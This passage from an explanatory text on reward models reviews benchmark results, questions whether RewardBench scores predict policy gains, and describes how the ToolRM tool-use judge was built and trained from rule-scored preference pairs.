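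One of the resulting models, with eight billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks for reward models. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. The smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 70.9, about the same as the team's previous model with 27 billion.

It is much less clear whether such scores lead to better policies. The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher than the new one on RewardBench, the oldest of the seven benchmarks (95.1 against 93.7). Across 31 open reward models, Liu and colleagues found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on the other benchmarks. They also cite studies in which RewardBench scores correlated weakly or even negatively with success in choosing the best of several responses or training a policy.

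Liu and colleagues report strong downstream performance for their own models, including when choosing among many responses. Choosing is an easier test of a reward model than training because the responses stay fixed, whereas a policy in training moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. The RRC experiments also showed that better ranking can bring little gain in training.

In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs for tool use, where rules can supply the labels. Their reward model, ToolRM, judges a single response in a conversation, such as a request to a flight-booking tool. Five language models each wrote a response, and a rule scored each one against a reference. The score is zero if the number of tool calls is wrong. Otherwise, it is the average of the scores for each call. A call with the right tool and two of three arguments correct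 earns 0.67.

The team dropped every conversation in which either all the scored responses were perfect or none were. If every response is perfect, there is nothing to compare, and a conversation with no perfect response may have a faulty reference. But this filter also removes tasks that were too hard for all five models, where guidance might help a policy most.

From the rest, they chose 30,000 pairs, balancing the sources and the strength of preference (the difference between the two scores) and giving priority to complex tasks, which have many calls and arguments. Balancing the strength of preference matters because a well-trained policy's attempts tend to resemble one another, and a judge trained only on large differences may miss a single wrong date. Llama 2 included the strength of preference in the loss, whereas here they used it only to select training pairs.

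ToolRM is trained with GRPO and receives a reward of 1 for picking the better of two responses and 0 otherwise. An earlier version that scored single responses learned to imitate the score distribution in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The pairwise version improved accuracy by up to 14.28% on the team's benchmark for judging tool calls, where it also outperformed much larger general models. Li and colleagues also report that it helps choose among several responses and correct mistakes. Neither use changes the policy's weights, so these gains don't show how accurate ToolRM would remain if a policy were trained on its judgments.
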